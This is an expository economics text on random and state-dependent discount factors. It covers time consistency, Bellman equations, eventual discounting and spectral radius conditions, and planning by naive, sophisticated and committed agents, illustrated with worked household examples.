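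It matters that the discount factor is positive. *Risk averse stochastic programming* (2018) distinguishes ordinary consistency in preferences, which guarantees that an optimal plan remains optimal only if it is the unique best one, from strict consistency, which guarantees this for every optimal plan. For example, someone who judges plans solely by their worst outcome may accept a careless plan for the expansion branch if the worst outcome lies in the recession branch, since improving the expansion plan would not change how they rank the whole. They may then want to revise it when the expansion arrives. A household with positive discount factors gives some weight to every branch that can occur, so its optimal plan neglects none of them.

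The same calculation fails under current-rate discounting. In an expansion in year 0, a payoff in year s has a weight of 0.97ˢ. If the economy has switched to recession by year t, the payoff's weight is then 0.90ˢ⁻ᵗ. The ratio of the first weight to the second grows by 7.8% for each further year of s, so no common factor can be taken outside the bracket. If year t is again an expansion, the ratio is 0.97ᵗ for every later year, and the plan does not change.

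Kubler and colleagues report a general result by Donaldson and Johnsen that explains the difference. Plans are time-consistent if and only if the later utility function in each state can be embedded in the earlier one. Let V(E) and V(R) be the values next year of continuing in an expansion or a recession. Under period-by-period discounting, the value of a plan made in an expansion is

u(c₀) + 0.97 × [ 0.85·V(E) + 0.15·V(R) ]

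V(R) enters the formula as a single term, so anything that raises V(R) also raises today's value. Under current-rate discounting, the household in an expansion replaces V(R) with its own assessment of the recession branch, discounting each further year by a factor of 0.97 instead of 0.90. A change that raises V(R) may lower that assessment. Embedding also allows many forms of preference other than the sum of discounted utilities used here. Chew and Epstein (1989) cite Donaldson and Johnsen for the finding that consistency alone does not imply expected utility.

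The period-by-period household is consistent even though it is neither stationary nor time-invariant. In a recession, its choice between 100 and 106 a year later depends on how far off the two payments are, which violates stationarity. Offered 100 now or 106 in a year, it takes the 100 in a recession and waits in an expansion, which violates time invariance. Both violations come from the state. The household makes the same choice when it gets the same offer in two expansions decades apart. Schwarz similarly concludes from the wine example that invariance and consistency together no longer imply stationarity if the definition of invariance takes the context into account.

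A discount rate that is drawn once passes the same test if the plan can depend on the outcome of the draw. All continuations after outcome ω are multiplied by the probability of ω and the same power of δ(ω), so the household has no reason to depart from its plan when it learns the rate.

### 100 next year or 106 the year after

The opening example shows how similar the two kinds of household can look. The household is in an expansion and can make one of three plans. The table gives each plan's value in next year's units, which is multiplied by 0.97 to get today's value.

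| Plan made in an expansion | Current rate | Period by period |
|---|---|---|
| Take 100 in either state | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Wait for 106 in either state | 102.8 | 101.7 |
| Wait in an expansion, take 100 in a recession | 102.4 | 102.4 |

At the current rate, the household values the later payment at 0.97 × 106 = 102.8, so it plans to wait whatever state comes next. If a recession arrives, it values the 106 at only 0.90 × 106 = 95.4 and takes the 100, contrary to its plan.

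Under period-by-period discounting, the household accounts for both possible discount factors. If it had to commit now to one choice for both states, it would choose to wait, which it values at (0.85 × 0.97 + 0.15 × 0.90) × 106 = 101.7. But a plan to take the 100 in a recession and wait otherwise is worth more, at 0.85 × 102.8 + 0.15 × 100 = 102.4. The household is therefore following its plan when a recession arrives and it takes the 100.

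The two households make the same choice in every state next year, so an observer who sees each of them wait in an expansion and take the 100 in a recession cannot tell which is inconsistent. Asking them in advance about sure payments does not help either, because in an expansion both would say they prefer 106 in two years to 100 in one. Under Halevy's definition, which covers only such payments, both would count as inconsistent.

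Choices between sure payments can mislead about whether a household's plans are consistent, even when the state has not changed. Suppose the later payment is 104 instead of 106, and the household must commit during an expansion. The period-by-period household allows for a possible recession, so it values the 104 at only 99.8 and commits to the 100. If the expansion continues, the 104 is worth 100.9, and the household would rather have chosen it. Its preference changes because it has learned that a recession did not come. The current-rate household, whose plans are in fact inconsistent, shows no reversal because it prefers the 104 in both years.

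The two households do respond differently to an offer of a binding contract. Suppose that during the expansion a bank offers to lock in the 106. The current-rate household knows that without the contract it has a 15% chance of taking the 100, which it now regards as a mistake, so it will pay up to 0.15 × (99.7 − 97.0) = 0.41 today for the contract. The period-by-period household wants to be free to take the 100 in a recession, when it values the 100 at 100 − 95.4 = 4.6 more than waiting. That freedom is worth 0.15 × 0.97 × 4.6 = 0.67 today, so the bank would have to pay the household at least that much to accept the contract.

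### Random discount rates do not by themselves cause inconsistency

Pirvu and Zhang say they show that stochastic rates of time preference lead to time-inconsistent strategies. Their calculation is correct for their objective, which discounts the whole future at the current state's rate. The investor's best plan then depends on the current state, so a plan made in one state stops being the best when the state changes. But they attribute this inconsistency to the randomness of the rate, when it comes from applying one rate to the whole future and then replacing it.

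Stachurski and Zhang provide the counterexample, in which the discount factor is just as random but discounts each period separately. They prove that an optimal plan exists and satisfies Bellman's principle of optimality as long as the expected product of the factors eventually falls below 1 from every starting state. Under this principle, a plan is optimal exactly when each choice is the best one in its state, given optimal choices from then on. The investor who reconsiders such a plan in a recession therefore has no reason to change it.

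Pirvu and Zhang's model needs only a small change to become consistent. They discount from s back to t by e^(−ρᵢ(s−t)), where i is the state at t. Suppose the investor instead adds up the rates of all the states between t and s and uses e^(−R(t,s)), where R(t,s) is the integral of the rate over that interval. For any date r in between, R(t,s) = R(t,r) + R(r,s), so

e^(−R(t,s)) = e^(−R(t,r)) × e^(−R(r,s))

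All plans that differ only after r now share the first factor on the right, so the proof for period-by-period discounting applies even though the rate is as random as before.

Inconsistency does not require randomness either. Even if everyone knows that a recession will begin next year, the household in an expansion still values the 106 at 102.8 using the current rate. It plans to wait, but next year it takes the 100. Pirvu and Zhang come close to the real cause when they write that "we allow investor to update the risk criterion".

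In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) proved that only a constant discount rate keeps plans consistent when the future is certain and the discount function λ depends only on the distance between the present and the date of consumption. The broader belief that only a constant rate is ever consistent goes back to this paper. As time passes in Strotz's model, the remaining dates get closer and λ gives them new weights. The original plan survives only if this multiplies all the weights by the same constant, and the only function with that property is λ(t) = kᵗ. Strotz called this the harmony case. In this case, a person who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 confirms the decision in 1957 because the relative importance of the two years is unchanged.

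Strotz explicitly allowed the weight on a date to depend on things other than how far away it is. Someone may care a great deal about drinking champagne on 26 September because the day is near or because it is their birthday. If the reason is their birthday, the weight stays the same as the day approaches, and their plans remain consistent. Period-by-period discounting extends this idea from dates to events. The household applies the factor of 0.90 to the recession year whether that year is a decade away or already under way.

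### Whether a rational household must be consistent

Drouhin calls time consistency a criterion of rationality, and Webb finds it compelling that people should choose what they planned to choose. One argument for this is that reversals cost money. Suppose again that a recession will certainly begin next year, and that the current-rate household holds a claim to 100 next year. In today's expansion it values that claim at 97.0 and a claim to 106 the year after at 99.7, so it will pay a trader 1 unit to exchange the earlier claim for the later one. Next year it prefers the 100 again and pays another unit to reverse the exchange. It ends up with its original claim and 2 units less, while the trader has taken no risk. A period-by-period household with the same knowledge values the later claim at 0.97 × 0.90 × 106 = 92.5, so it refuses the first exchange.

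A current-rate household that foresees the second exchange will refuse the first one too, so the example supports foresight more than consistency. Strotz took this position. He saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person who is in conflict with their later self, provided they take the conflict into account. They can bind themselves in advance or choose the best plan they will actually follow.

Even with foresight, the household still loses the 0.41 units that a binding contract would be worth to it. Losses from inconsistency may be modest in practice. Kubler and colleagues simulate investors whose plans are inconsistent because of how they evaluate risk, and find losses of about 1% or less in several plausible settings and about 4% in a less favourable one. These results show that an inconsistent plan can be nearly as good as a consistent one, though the figures do not carry over directly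 to a household whose plans are inconsistent because its β changes.

People also seem to want protection from their later choices. Strotz chose to receive his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He also pointed to Christmas savings clubs, whose low returns make them hard to justify otherwise. He found it more puzzling that people do not bind themselves more often. His explanation was that people are uncertain about what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they also want to keep their options open. If few households restrict access to their savings before a recession, they may value flexibility, so their behavior does not show that their plans are consistent.

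However, a household that has changed its mind may have as good a claim to decide as it had before. Schwarz accepts, for the sake of argument, that a person's earlier and later selves should agree, but only if the person's basic preferences stay the same. The current-rate household does not meet this condition because its patience changes. Strotz went further and described the individual over time as "an infinity of individuals", comparing them to a family of brothers. The eldest always divides the income from an estate, but each year the eldest dies and the next takes over with different favourites. An outsider who wants to respect the family's wishes has to decide which brother's wishes to follow.

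Strotz suggested a practical rule: people can be trusted to decide how much to save for the rest of their lives, as long as the plan starts a couple of years from now. This makes sense if impatience is mainly a craving for immediate pleasure, because people then judge distant choices more calmly. But the rule does not help to choose between a plan made in an expansion and one made in a recession. A current-rate household discounts the distant future at 3.1% a year in an expansion and 11.1% in a recession, so moving the starting date leaves the disagreement unchanged.

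The answer depends more on why patience falls. Fisher thought that poverty weakens foresight and self-control. If recessions do the same, the household has good reason to trust the plan it made in the expansion. But it has no special reason to follow that plan if hard times lead it to a view about the future that it would endorse on reflection. Sometimes β may not have changed. Halevy notes that a person without ready cash or access to credit may become very impatient for money. Such a person has a need that a good plan should have provided for.

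The period-by-period household loses little of value by abandoning time invariance. Webb mentions the argument for time invariance that no calendar date should count as special. This household can agree, because it responds to the state of the economy and never to the date. It does, however, give up planning by today's patience alone. It includes the recession's discount factor of 0.90 in its calculation from the start so that it will not want to change its plan when a recession comes. A household that regards its impatience in recessions as an error has no reason to do this just to make its plans consistent. It would do better to discount at the rate it believes in and look for a way to commit itself to the resulting plan.

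## Finding the best plan under period-by-period discounting

A household that discounts period by period has no reason to abandon its best contingent plan once it has found it, but over an infinite horizon it cannot compare the infinitely many possible plans one by one. Dynamic programming, the standard method, replaces the search with an equation that links this year to the next. If the discount factor is constant and below 1, a short proof shows that the equation has exactly one solution. That proof fails when the factor sometimes reaches 1, as it does in several published models, so economists have looked for a weaker condition that still guarantees a best plan.

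### The Bellman equation

Let x stand for whatever the household carries over from one year to the next, such as its savings, and z for the state of the economy. The value function V(x, z) is the discounted utility that the household can get from now on if it always chooses as well as possible. It satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, which Stachurski and Zhang extend to a varying discount factor:

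V(x, z) = max over x′ of { F(x, z, x′) + β(z) × E[ V(x′, z′) ] }

Here x′ is what the household carries into next year, F is this year's utility, and z′ is next year's state, which the household can only forecast from z. The textbook version has a constant β in place of β(z). The equation includes only the coming year's discount factor because V(x′, z′) already contains the later ones.

Suppose the household in the running example owns a field that yields 1 unit a year. It can sell the field at any time for 20 units, but then gets no further yield. The only thing it carries over is the field, so the value of owning it depends on the state alone:

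V(E) = max{ 20, 1 + 0.97 × [0.85·V(E) + 0.15·V(R)] }

V(R) = max{ 20, 1 + 0.90 × [0.40·V(E) + 0.60·V(R)] }

The solution is V(E) = 22.28 and V(R) = 20, so the household keeps the field in an expansion and sells it in a recession. Keeping it for one more year in a recession would be worth 1 + 0.90 × (0.40 × 22.28 + 0.60 × 20) = 19.82, slightly less than the price of 20. If the household could never sell, the field would be worth 21.36 in an expansion and 18.89 in a recession.

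A computer can find the solution by value function iteration. It starts with any guess for V, puts it into the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. If the first guess is zero, the next four guesses for V(E) are 20, 20.40, 20.73 and 21.00, and after thirty rounds the guesses are within 0.01 of the answer.

### Why the usual proof needs factors below 1

The usual proof that this procedure works shows that any two starting guesses converge. Suppose the guesses differ by at most d in any state. The equation multiplies next year's value by at most 0.97, so after one round the value of each option differs by at most 0.97d, and so does the value of the best option. After n rounds the gap is at most 0.97ⁿ × d, which approaches zero as n grows. A contraction is an operation that, like this one, shrinks every gap by at least a fixed proportion. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees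 that the equation has exactly one solution and that repeated rounds converge to it from any starting guess.

In general, the proof needs an upper bound below 1 on the discount factor across all states. The running example meets this condition because both its factors are below 1. In *Dynamic Programming*, Sargent and Stachurski (2024) consider the condition too strict for many applications. For example, a firm that discounts its profits at the real interest rate has a factor above 1 whenever that rate is negative. They cite historical research by Farmer and colleagues that finds a negative rate about a third of the time. This evidence concerns market rates, not patience, but models of near-zero interest rates also let β itself exceed 1.

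Suppose the household becomes more patient in a recession, with a discount factor of 0.95 in an expansion and 1.03 in a recession, and the transition probabilities stay the same. After one round, two guesses that start 10 units apart in both states can be 9.5 apart in an expansion but 10.3 apart in a recession. The gap in a recession has grown, so a round is no longer a contraction.

### Eventual discounting

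Over the next three rounds, the largest possible gap in a recession falls from 10.3 to 10.28, 10.12 and then 9.90. It drops below 10 because four years that begin in a recession will probably include some expansion years, when the discount factor is 0.95.

Stachurski and Zhang turn this observation into a general condition. Let rₙ be the expected product of the first n discount factors, calculated from the starting state in which it is largest:

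rₙ = max over z₀ of E[ β(z₀) × β(z₁) × … × β(zₙ₋₁) ]

Eventual discounting holds if rₙ is below 1 for some n. For the household that is more patient in recessions, r₁ is 1.03 but r₄ is 0.990, so the condition holds. If the discount factor is a constant β, the condition reduces to β < 1.

The proof treats n rounds as a single operation, Tⁿ, where T is one round. Stachurski and Zhang show that Tⁿ multiplies the gap between any two guesses by at most rₙ. The household's choice of x′ does not affect this bound, because the discount factors depend only on the state of the economy, which the household cannot influence. If rₙ is below 1, then Tⁿ is a contraction, so by Banach's theorem exactly one V* satisfies TⁿV* = V*.

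We still need to show that V* solves the original one-round equation, TV* = V*. Applying T to both sides of TⁿV* = V* gives T(TⁿV*) = TV*. The order of the rounds makes no difference, so Tⁿ(TV*) = TV*, and n rounds leave TV* unchanged. V* is the only function with that property, so TV* = V*. Iteration therefore still reaches the solution, though a single round may move the guess further away from it.

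No plan can be worth more than V*. Following any fixed rule for one year, with V* as the value of the future, gives at most TV* = V*. Repeating this step gives the rule's lifetime value, which is also at most V*. The household can attain V* by making the best choice in the Bellman equation every year.

The full theorem also requires utility to be bounded and continuous, and the available choices to form a closed and bounded set that changes continuously with the situation. The Bellman equation then has exactly one bounded continuous solution, which is the value function. An optimal policy, a rule that specifies a choice for each situation, exists and satisfies Bellman's principle. Both value function iteration and policy iteration converge. Weakening the condition therefore loses little, except that convergence may take several rounds to become apparent.

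Policy iteration starts from a policy instead of a guess for V. The computer calculates the exact value of following that policy for ever, finds the best choice in each state given those values, and repeats the process with the new policy. For the field, it might start with "never sell", which is worth 21.36 in an expansion and 18.89 in a recession. In a recession, selling is better than keeping the field, so the new policy is "sell in a recession", which is worth 22.28 in an expansion and 20 in a recession. Another round leaves this policy unchanged, so it is optimal. Value function iteration took thirty rounds to get close to these values.

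Sargent and Stachurski prove that policy iteration finds an exactly optimal policy in finitely many steps when there are finitely many states and choices. But valuing each policy exactly can be slow in a large problem. They also describe optimistic policy iteration, which applies each policy a fixed number of times instead of solving for its value. In their example of a firm managing its stock under varying interest rates, about 50 applications per step made the calculation roughly ten times as fast as value function iteration.

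Toda (2021), in *Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting*, avoids the need for several rounds by keeping a separate gap for each state instead of recording only the largest. Each round then multiplies the list of gaps by a matrix, and a theorem by A. I. Perov guarantees a unique solution if repeated multiplication by that matrix shrinks every list to zero. The proof is shorter, though Toda gives it only for finitely many states of the economy.

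*Dynamic Programming with State-Action-Dependent Discounting* (Yeh, 2024) shows that the gaps also shrink in every round if the gap in each state is given a suitable weight. For the household that is more patient in recessions, a gap of 11.61 in a recession can count the same as a gap of 10 in an expansion. After one round, these gaps are at most 11.29 and 9.73, so both have shrunk by at least 2.7%.

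### The spectral radius test

Checking rₙ for one horizon after another could take a long time, and failing at the first hundred horizons would not prove that the condition never holds. With finitely many states, a single calculation settles it. Take the matrix of transition probabilities and multiply each row by the discount factor of the state that the row starts from. For the running example, this gives

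| From | To expansion | To recession |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 0.97 × 0.85 = 0.8245 | 0.97 × 0.15 = 0.1455 |
| Recession | 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.3600 | 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.5400 |

Raising this matrix to the nth power and adding up each row gives the expected product of n factors from each starting state. The long-run behaviour of these expected products depends on the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. For a matrix without negative entries, the spectral radius is an eigenvalue. Stachurski and Zhang prove that eventual discounting holds if and only if the spectral radius is below 1.

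The eigenvalues of the matrix solve λ² − 1.3645λ + 0.39285 = 0, which gives 0.952 and 0.413. The spectral radius is therefore 0.952, which is below one, so the running example passes the test. At long horizons, the household's weight on the future is also multiplied by about 0.952 each year. Starting in an expansion, the weight falls from 0.630 at ten years to 0.234 at thirty, an average factor of 0.952 a year.

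In the model of government spending by Christiano, Eichenbaum and Rebelo, the discount factor never returns to 1.02 once it has dropped, so the two eigenvalues are the later factor, which is below 1, and 1.02p. Here p is the probability that the high factor lasts another period. Since p is at most 0.82, 1.02p is at most 0.836, and the condition holds. The condition would fail only if p were at least 0.980, which would make the patient episode last at least 51 periods on average. At p = 0.82 it lasts fewer than six on average.

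Hills and colleagues' model of near-zero interest rates passes by a much smaller margin. Its discount factor often exceeds 1, and Stachurski and Zhang calculate a spectral radius of 0.9996. They report 0.9953 for a similar model by Nakata and 0.9469 for the wealth study by Hubmer, Krusell and Smith, where the discount factor stays well below 1.

| Model | Mean factor | Spectral radius |
|---|---|---|
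| Running example | 0.9509 | 0.9517 |
| Household more patient in recessions | 0.9718 | 0.9729 |
| Hubmer, Krusell and Smith | 0.9440 | 0.9469 |
| Nakata | 0.9950 | 0.9953 |
| Hills and colleagues | 0.9988 | 0.9996 |

Small differences in the spectral radius matter when it is close to 1. If the discount factor in the model by Hills and colleagues were constant at its mean, one unit of utility per period forever would be worth 800 units today. With a spectral radius of 0.9996, it is worth roughly 2,500.

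### Why persistence matters

The spectral radius exceeds the mean factor in every row of the table because the states persist, so high factors tend to be multiplied together. If the draws were independent, the spectral radius would equal the mean, and eventual discounting would hold whenever the mean was below 1, however widely the factor varied.

The discount factor in the study by Hubmer, Krusell and Smith varies less than the one in the model by Hills and colleagues, but its deviations last far longer. Because of this persistence, the spectral radius exceeds the mean by more in the first study (0.0029) than in the second (0.0009).

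Stachurski and Zhang give a formula for the case in which the logarithm of the factor follows an autoregressive process with mean μ, persistence ρ and shocks of standard deviation σ. The spectral radius is then approximately

exp( μ + σ² / (2(1 − ρ)²) )

The formula has (1 − ρ)² in the denominator, so the effect of the persistence ρ grows rapidly as ρ approaches 1. With μ = −0.05 and σ = 0.02, the formula gives 0.970 at ρ = 0.90, 0.981 at ρ = 0.92 and 1.006 at ρ = 0.94. The condition fails in the last case, even though the average discount factor is only about 0.953.

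The effect of persistence is small at the length of ordinary business cycles. For the household with discount factors of 0.95 and 1.03, expansions and recessions would both have to last about eleven times as long, or 73 and 27 years on average, before the spectral radius reached 1. Persistence therefore poses little risk in a model where β follows the business cycle, unless the mean factor is already very close to 1.

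Persistence has no effect when the variation comes from a bounded shock Z to the desirability of consumption. Multiplying the factors b × Zₜ₊₁/Zₜ together cancels every Z except the first and last. Stachurski and Zhang prove that eventual discounting then holds if and only if b is below 1. In the earlier example with b = 0.95, the spectral radius is therefore exactly 0.95, even though the factor sometimes exceeds 1.

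### What happens when the condition fails

Suppose the patient episode in the model by Christiano, Eichenbaum and Rebelo continued with probability 0.99, and the factor afterwards were 0.97. One unit of utility per period for ever is worth 33.3 once the episode is over. During the episode, its value would have to satisfy

V = 1 + 1.02 × (0.99·V + 0.01 × 33.3)

The only solution is V = −137, which cannot be the value of a stream of positive payoffs. The discounted sum is infinite because the paths on which the episode has not yet ended contribute 1.0098ⁿ to the weight on period n, an amount that grows with n. Value function iteration would produce larger and larger numbers and never converge. The household could not even rank two units per period above one, because both streams have infinite value.

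Stachurski and Zhang show that when each period's payoff lies between two positive constants, lifetime value is finite if and only if the spectral radius is below 1. For positive payoffs that depend only on the state, Yeh proves that the Bellman equation has no bounded continuous solution unless eventual discounting holds. Toda shows that the ratio of an asset's price to its dividend is finite if and only if the spectral radius is below 1 for a matrix that contains dividend growth and the market's discount factors instead of the household's.

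Some problems have a best plan even without discounting, because the payoffs or costs eventually stop. In *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity*, Peng, Stachurski and Yang (2026) study a decision-maker who pays a running cost each period until choosing to pay an exit cost and stop. They mainly assume that a decision-maker who stops as soon as the exit cost is no higher than the running cost will eventually stop with certainty, and that the expected total cost of doing so stays within a fixed bound. They prove that an optimal policy exists and that value and policy iteration both converge. Their general theorem replaces the contraction requirement with the condition that, for each fixed policy, repeated updating leads from any initial guess to the same value. Eventual discounting is therefore necessary for a household that receives utility every year forever, but not for every infinite-horizon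 problem.

### Saving when utility has no upper limit

Many common utility functions are unbounded, so the main theorem does not cover them directly. One example is u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), where a higher γ means that an extra unit of consumption loses value faster as consumption rises. If γ is below 1 and wealth can grow without limit, utility can too. Lifetime value may then be infinite even if the discount factor is below 1.

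In an earlier paper, Toda solved a saving problem of this kind for a household that has no labour income and earns a gross return R(z), which is 1 plus the interest rate, on its savings. *Unique Solutions to Power-Transformed Affine Systems* (2022) restates the result that a solution exists if and only if the spectral radius is below 1 after each β(z) is multiplied by R(z)^(1−γ). The household then consumes a fixed share of its wealth in each state.

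If the household in the running example has this utility function with γ = 0.5 and faces a constant interest rate of 5%, the spectral radius is 0.952 × √1.05 = 0.975. This is below 1, so a best plan exists. Solving the Bellman equation shows that the household consumes 4.6% of its wealth in an expansion and 5.9% in a recession. If the interest rate were above 10.4%, the spectral radius would exceed 1 and no plan would be best, because the household could reach any level of discounted utility by postponing consumption for long enough.

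With labour income, the condition that involves γ is no longer necessary, according to *A Theory of the Saving Rate of the Rich* (2020). *The Income Fluctuation Problem and the Evolution of Wealth* (2019) instead requires two products to shrink in the long run: the product of the discount factors, and the product of the discount factors and returns. At an interest rate of 5%, the running example only just meets the second requirement, with a spectral radius of 0.9993. In an expansion, β × R exceeds 1 (0.97 × 1.05 = 1.019), but this does not violate the condition because discounting has to outweigh returns only on average over the long run, as *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* (2025) points out.

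These papers on saving with labour income use the Euler equation, which compares the value of an extra unit of consumption this year and next. *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions* (2023) uses the Bellman equation and measures gaps between candidate value functions relative to the size of wealth. It proves that the value function is unique if the spectral radius stays below 1 when each discount factor is multiplied by the gross return wherever that return exceeds 1.

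### Epstein–Zin preferences

The models so far use one utility function to describe both how much a household dislikes risk and how willing it is to move consumption between years. Epstein–Zin preferences, common in finance, separate the two. Lifetime utility U satisfies

Uₜ = { cₜ^(1−1/ψ) + βₜ × [ E(Uₜ₊₁^(1−γ)) ]^((1−1/ψ)/(1−γ)) }^(1/(1−1/ψ))

Here γ measures aversion to risk, and a higher ψ means more willingness to move consumption between years. Stachurski and Zhang study the case in which both exceed 1. Value function iteration is then not a contraction in the usual sense, even over many rounds. Their proof instead uses the fact that the right-hand side rises with future utility, but at a diminishing rate. They find that an optimal policy exists if the spectral radius is below 1 when each discount factor is raised to the power 1/(1 − 1/ψ) and then multiplied by the gross return.

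With ψ = 1.5, the power is 3. If log β follows an autoregressive process, this power multiplies the effect of average impatience on the logarithm of the spectral radius by 3 and the effect of persistent variation by 9. As ψ approaches 1, the effect of variation dominates and the condition fails. Stachurski and Zhang use this to explain a puzzle found by de Groot and colleagues, that responses to discount-factor shocks in a macroeconomic model exploded as ψ approached 1. The household's problem probably had no well-defined solution there.

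The condition also fails in a well-known asset-pricing model by Albuquerque and colleagues, in which ψ is about 1.46. Simulations over 1,000 periods give an estimated spectral radius of 1.013. This does not prove the model is wrong, because nobody has shown that the condition is necessary for Epstein–Zin preferences. But Albuquerque and colleagues assumed that the household's problem had a solution and derived asset prices from it without solving the problem directly, so their results do not show whether one exists.

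### When choices affect the discount factor

So far, the household has been unable to influence its discount factor. Sargent and Stachurski let the factor depend on the current situation, the household's choice and next year's situation. Different policies then produce different products of discount factors, so testing a single matrix is no longer enough. With finitely many situations and choices, the main results still hold if every policy passes the spectral radius test.

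Suppose that in a recession the household can pay for advice that raises its discount factor for that year from 0.90 to 1.02. The spectral radius is 0.952 if the household never takes the advice and 0.984 if it takes it in every recession year. Both are below one, so both policies pass the test. If the advice instead raised the factor to 1.08, always taking it in a recession would fail the test. The household could then make its lifetime value infinite by following that policy, provided that it still received some positive utility each year.

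Yeh extends the theory to infinitely many situations and choices, where testing each policy separately is impractical. Yeh instead considers a household that always makes the choices that maximize the expected product of its future discount factors. If this maximum product falls below 1 at some horizon, an optimal policy exists and value function iteration finds the value function.

The theory covers Uzawa preferences, under which higher consumption makes people less patient. Yeh combines them with the random factor Z from Hubmer, Krusell and Smith, so that β = Z × (1 + c)^(−ψ), where c is consumption and ψ is now a positive constant measuring how strongly consumption reduces patience. Since β never exceeds Z, the spectral radius is at most 0.9469 whatever the household does. The theory also covers a model by Becker and Mulligan in which people can invest in becoming more patient.

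A choice that ends the problem can be treated as one with a discount factor of zero. When the household sells its field, for example, it receives 20 units and the field's future yield no longer counts. *Discrete-time control with non-constant discount factor* (Jasso-Fuentes, Menaldi and Prieto-Rumeau, 2020) allows factors of exactly 0 or 1, treats stopping problems as a special case, and applies its results to pollution accumulation.

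*Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also allows the discount factor to change with the date. Its proof bounds the gap between two policies by multiplying the largest possible factors from each period. This is stricter than eventual discounting, which averages over the paths the economy may take. For the household with factors of 0.95 and 1.03, the bound would be 1.03ⁿ, which never shrinks. *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (2026) adds an opponent whose gains are the first player's losses. Either player can end the game, and repeated rounds still converge to a single value under the paper's conditions.

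## Planning when later selves will use a different rate

The Bellman equation does not work for a household that discounts the future at the current rate, because the equation uses next year's value as next year's household would calculate it. If the state has changed, that household uses a different discount factor, and no single plan is best from both points of view. Economists therefore treat the problem as a game between the household's successive selves, an idea that goes back to Strotz. A self is the household at one date, with the discount factor of that date's state. Each self decides only what to do in its own year, but it also cares about later years.

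### Three kinds of agent

Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo distinguish three standard ways to behave when later selves will use a different rate. A committed agent works out the best plan today and follows it, whatever later selves would prefer. A naive agent works out the same plan and expects to follow it, but recalculates at every date and switches to whatever then looks best. A sophisticated agent knows how later selves will choose and makes the best plan given those choices.

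The sophisticated agent's behaviour is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a rule that specifies an action for every date and situation. No self can do better by its own standards by departing from the rule if all later selves follow it. This condition also applies in situations that the agent would never reach by following the rule, so no self's plan depends on a later self doing something it would not choose to do.

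We can find the equilibrium by backward induction if there are finitely many dates, starting with the last self and working back to the first. Suppose the household is in an expansion and owns a cask of whisky, which it can sell for 99.5 now, 100 next year or 106 the year after. As before, it will wait for the 106 if next year is an expansion and take the 100 if next year is a recession. Today it values those payments at 99.7 and 97.0 respectively. Keeping the cask is therefore worth 0.85 × 99.7 + 0.15 × 97.0 = 99.3, so the sophisticated household sells at once for 99.5.

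| Agent | This year | Next year, if an expansion | Next year, if a recession | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | Keeps the cask | Keeps it | Keeps it | 99.7 |
| Naive | Keeps the cask | Keeps it | Sells for 100 | 99.3 |
| Sophisticated | Sells for 99.5 | – | – | 99.5 |

The naive household expects to get 99.7, but its actual behaviour is worth only 99.3. The sophisticated household is just as patient this year as the other two, but it sells first, so an observer could easily mistake its foresight for impatience.

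### Dividing wealth over three years

The three agents can also behave almost alike. Suppose the household has wealth of 1 to spend over three years, earns no interest, and has logarithmic utility. It is in an expansion now, so it gives the three years weights of 1, 0.97 and 0.9409, which add up to 2.9109. With logarithmic utility, the best plan divides wealth in proportion to the weights, so the household plans to spend 0.344, 0.333 and 0.323 in the three years.

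The household then has 0.656 left for the last two years. If the expansion continues, it divides this in the ratio 1 to 0.97, as planned, but in a recession it uses the ratio 1 to 0.90.

| Agent | Year 0 | Years 1 and 2, if year 1 is an expansion | Years 1 and 2, if year 1 is a recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 0.344 | 0.333 and 0.323 | 0.333 and 0.323 |
| Naive | 0.344 | 0.333 and 0.323 | 0.346 and 0.311 |
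| Sophisticated | 0.344 | 0.333 and 0.323 | 0.346 and 0.311 |

It may seem odd that the sophisticated household does not change its spending in year 0, since it knows that a recession would upset the plan. Let w be the wealth it leaves for later, and s the share of w that it will spend in year 1. This share is 1/1.97 = 0.508 in an expansion and 1/1.90 = 0.526 in a recession. From today's point of view, the last two years are worth

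0.97 × ln(s·w) + 0.9409 × ln((1 − s)·w) = 1.9109 × ln w + a term that depends only on s

The household cannot change s by leaving more or less wealth, so the last term does not affect its choice of w. It chooses w to maximise ln(1 − w) + 1.9109 × ln w, as it would if it could commit.

According to *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Pollak noticed in 1968 that naive and sophisticated plans always agree when utility is logarithmic and additive, whatever the discounting. Donaldson and Selden later showed that a household whose tastes never change could have chosen the same plan. In this example, that household would discount period by period, with a factor of 0.975 in year 0 and the usual 0.97 or 0.90 in year 1. An observer could not tell from spending alone which household's tastes had changed.

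Over an infinite horizon, the weights add up to 1/(1 − β), so the current-rate household spends 3% of its wealth a year in an expansion and 10% in a recession. With the same discount factors and logarithmic utility, a household that discounts period by period spends 4.7% and 5.3%. Its spending rate varies much less because it takes into account that neither state will last.

### Why other utility functions give a different answer

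From the expansion self's perspective, a recession self spends the remaining wealth too quickly. Each unit saved today therefore benefits the expansion self less than it would under commitment, much as if the interest rate had fallen. A lower return makes saving less attractive, but it also requires the household to save more to reach a given level of future consumption. With logarithmic utility, these two effects cancel out.

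The two effects do not cancel for the utility function c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ) when γ differs from 1. The sophisticated household spends more at the start than the naive one if γ is below 1, because the first effect is then stronger, and less if γ is above 1. With γ = 0.5, first-year spending in the three-year example is 0.35388 for the sophisticated household and 0.35383 for the naive one.

The gap is tiny because the household can divide its wealth as finely as it likes, and a recession self departs only slightly from the plan. The whisky example combines linear utility with an all-or-nothing choice, so a small difference in value can reverse the decision.

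### What commitment is worth

In the choice between 100 next year and 106 the year after, only a sophisticated household would pay the 0.41 that a binding contract is worth during an expansion. A naive household would pay nothing, because it does not expect to change its mind. The contract must also be hard to escape, because once the recession has come, the household would pay up to 100 − 95.4 = 4.6 to get out of it.

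The two selves disagree only if the later payment is between 103.1 and 111.1. Within this range, the value of commitment rises with the payment, reaching 1.13 at the top. Above the range, commitment is worth nothing because even a recession self will wait.

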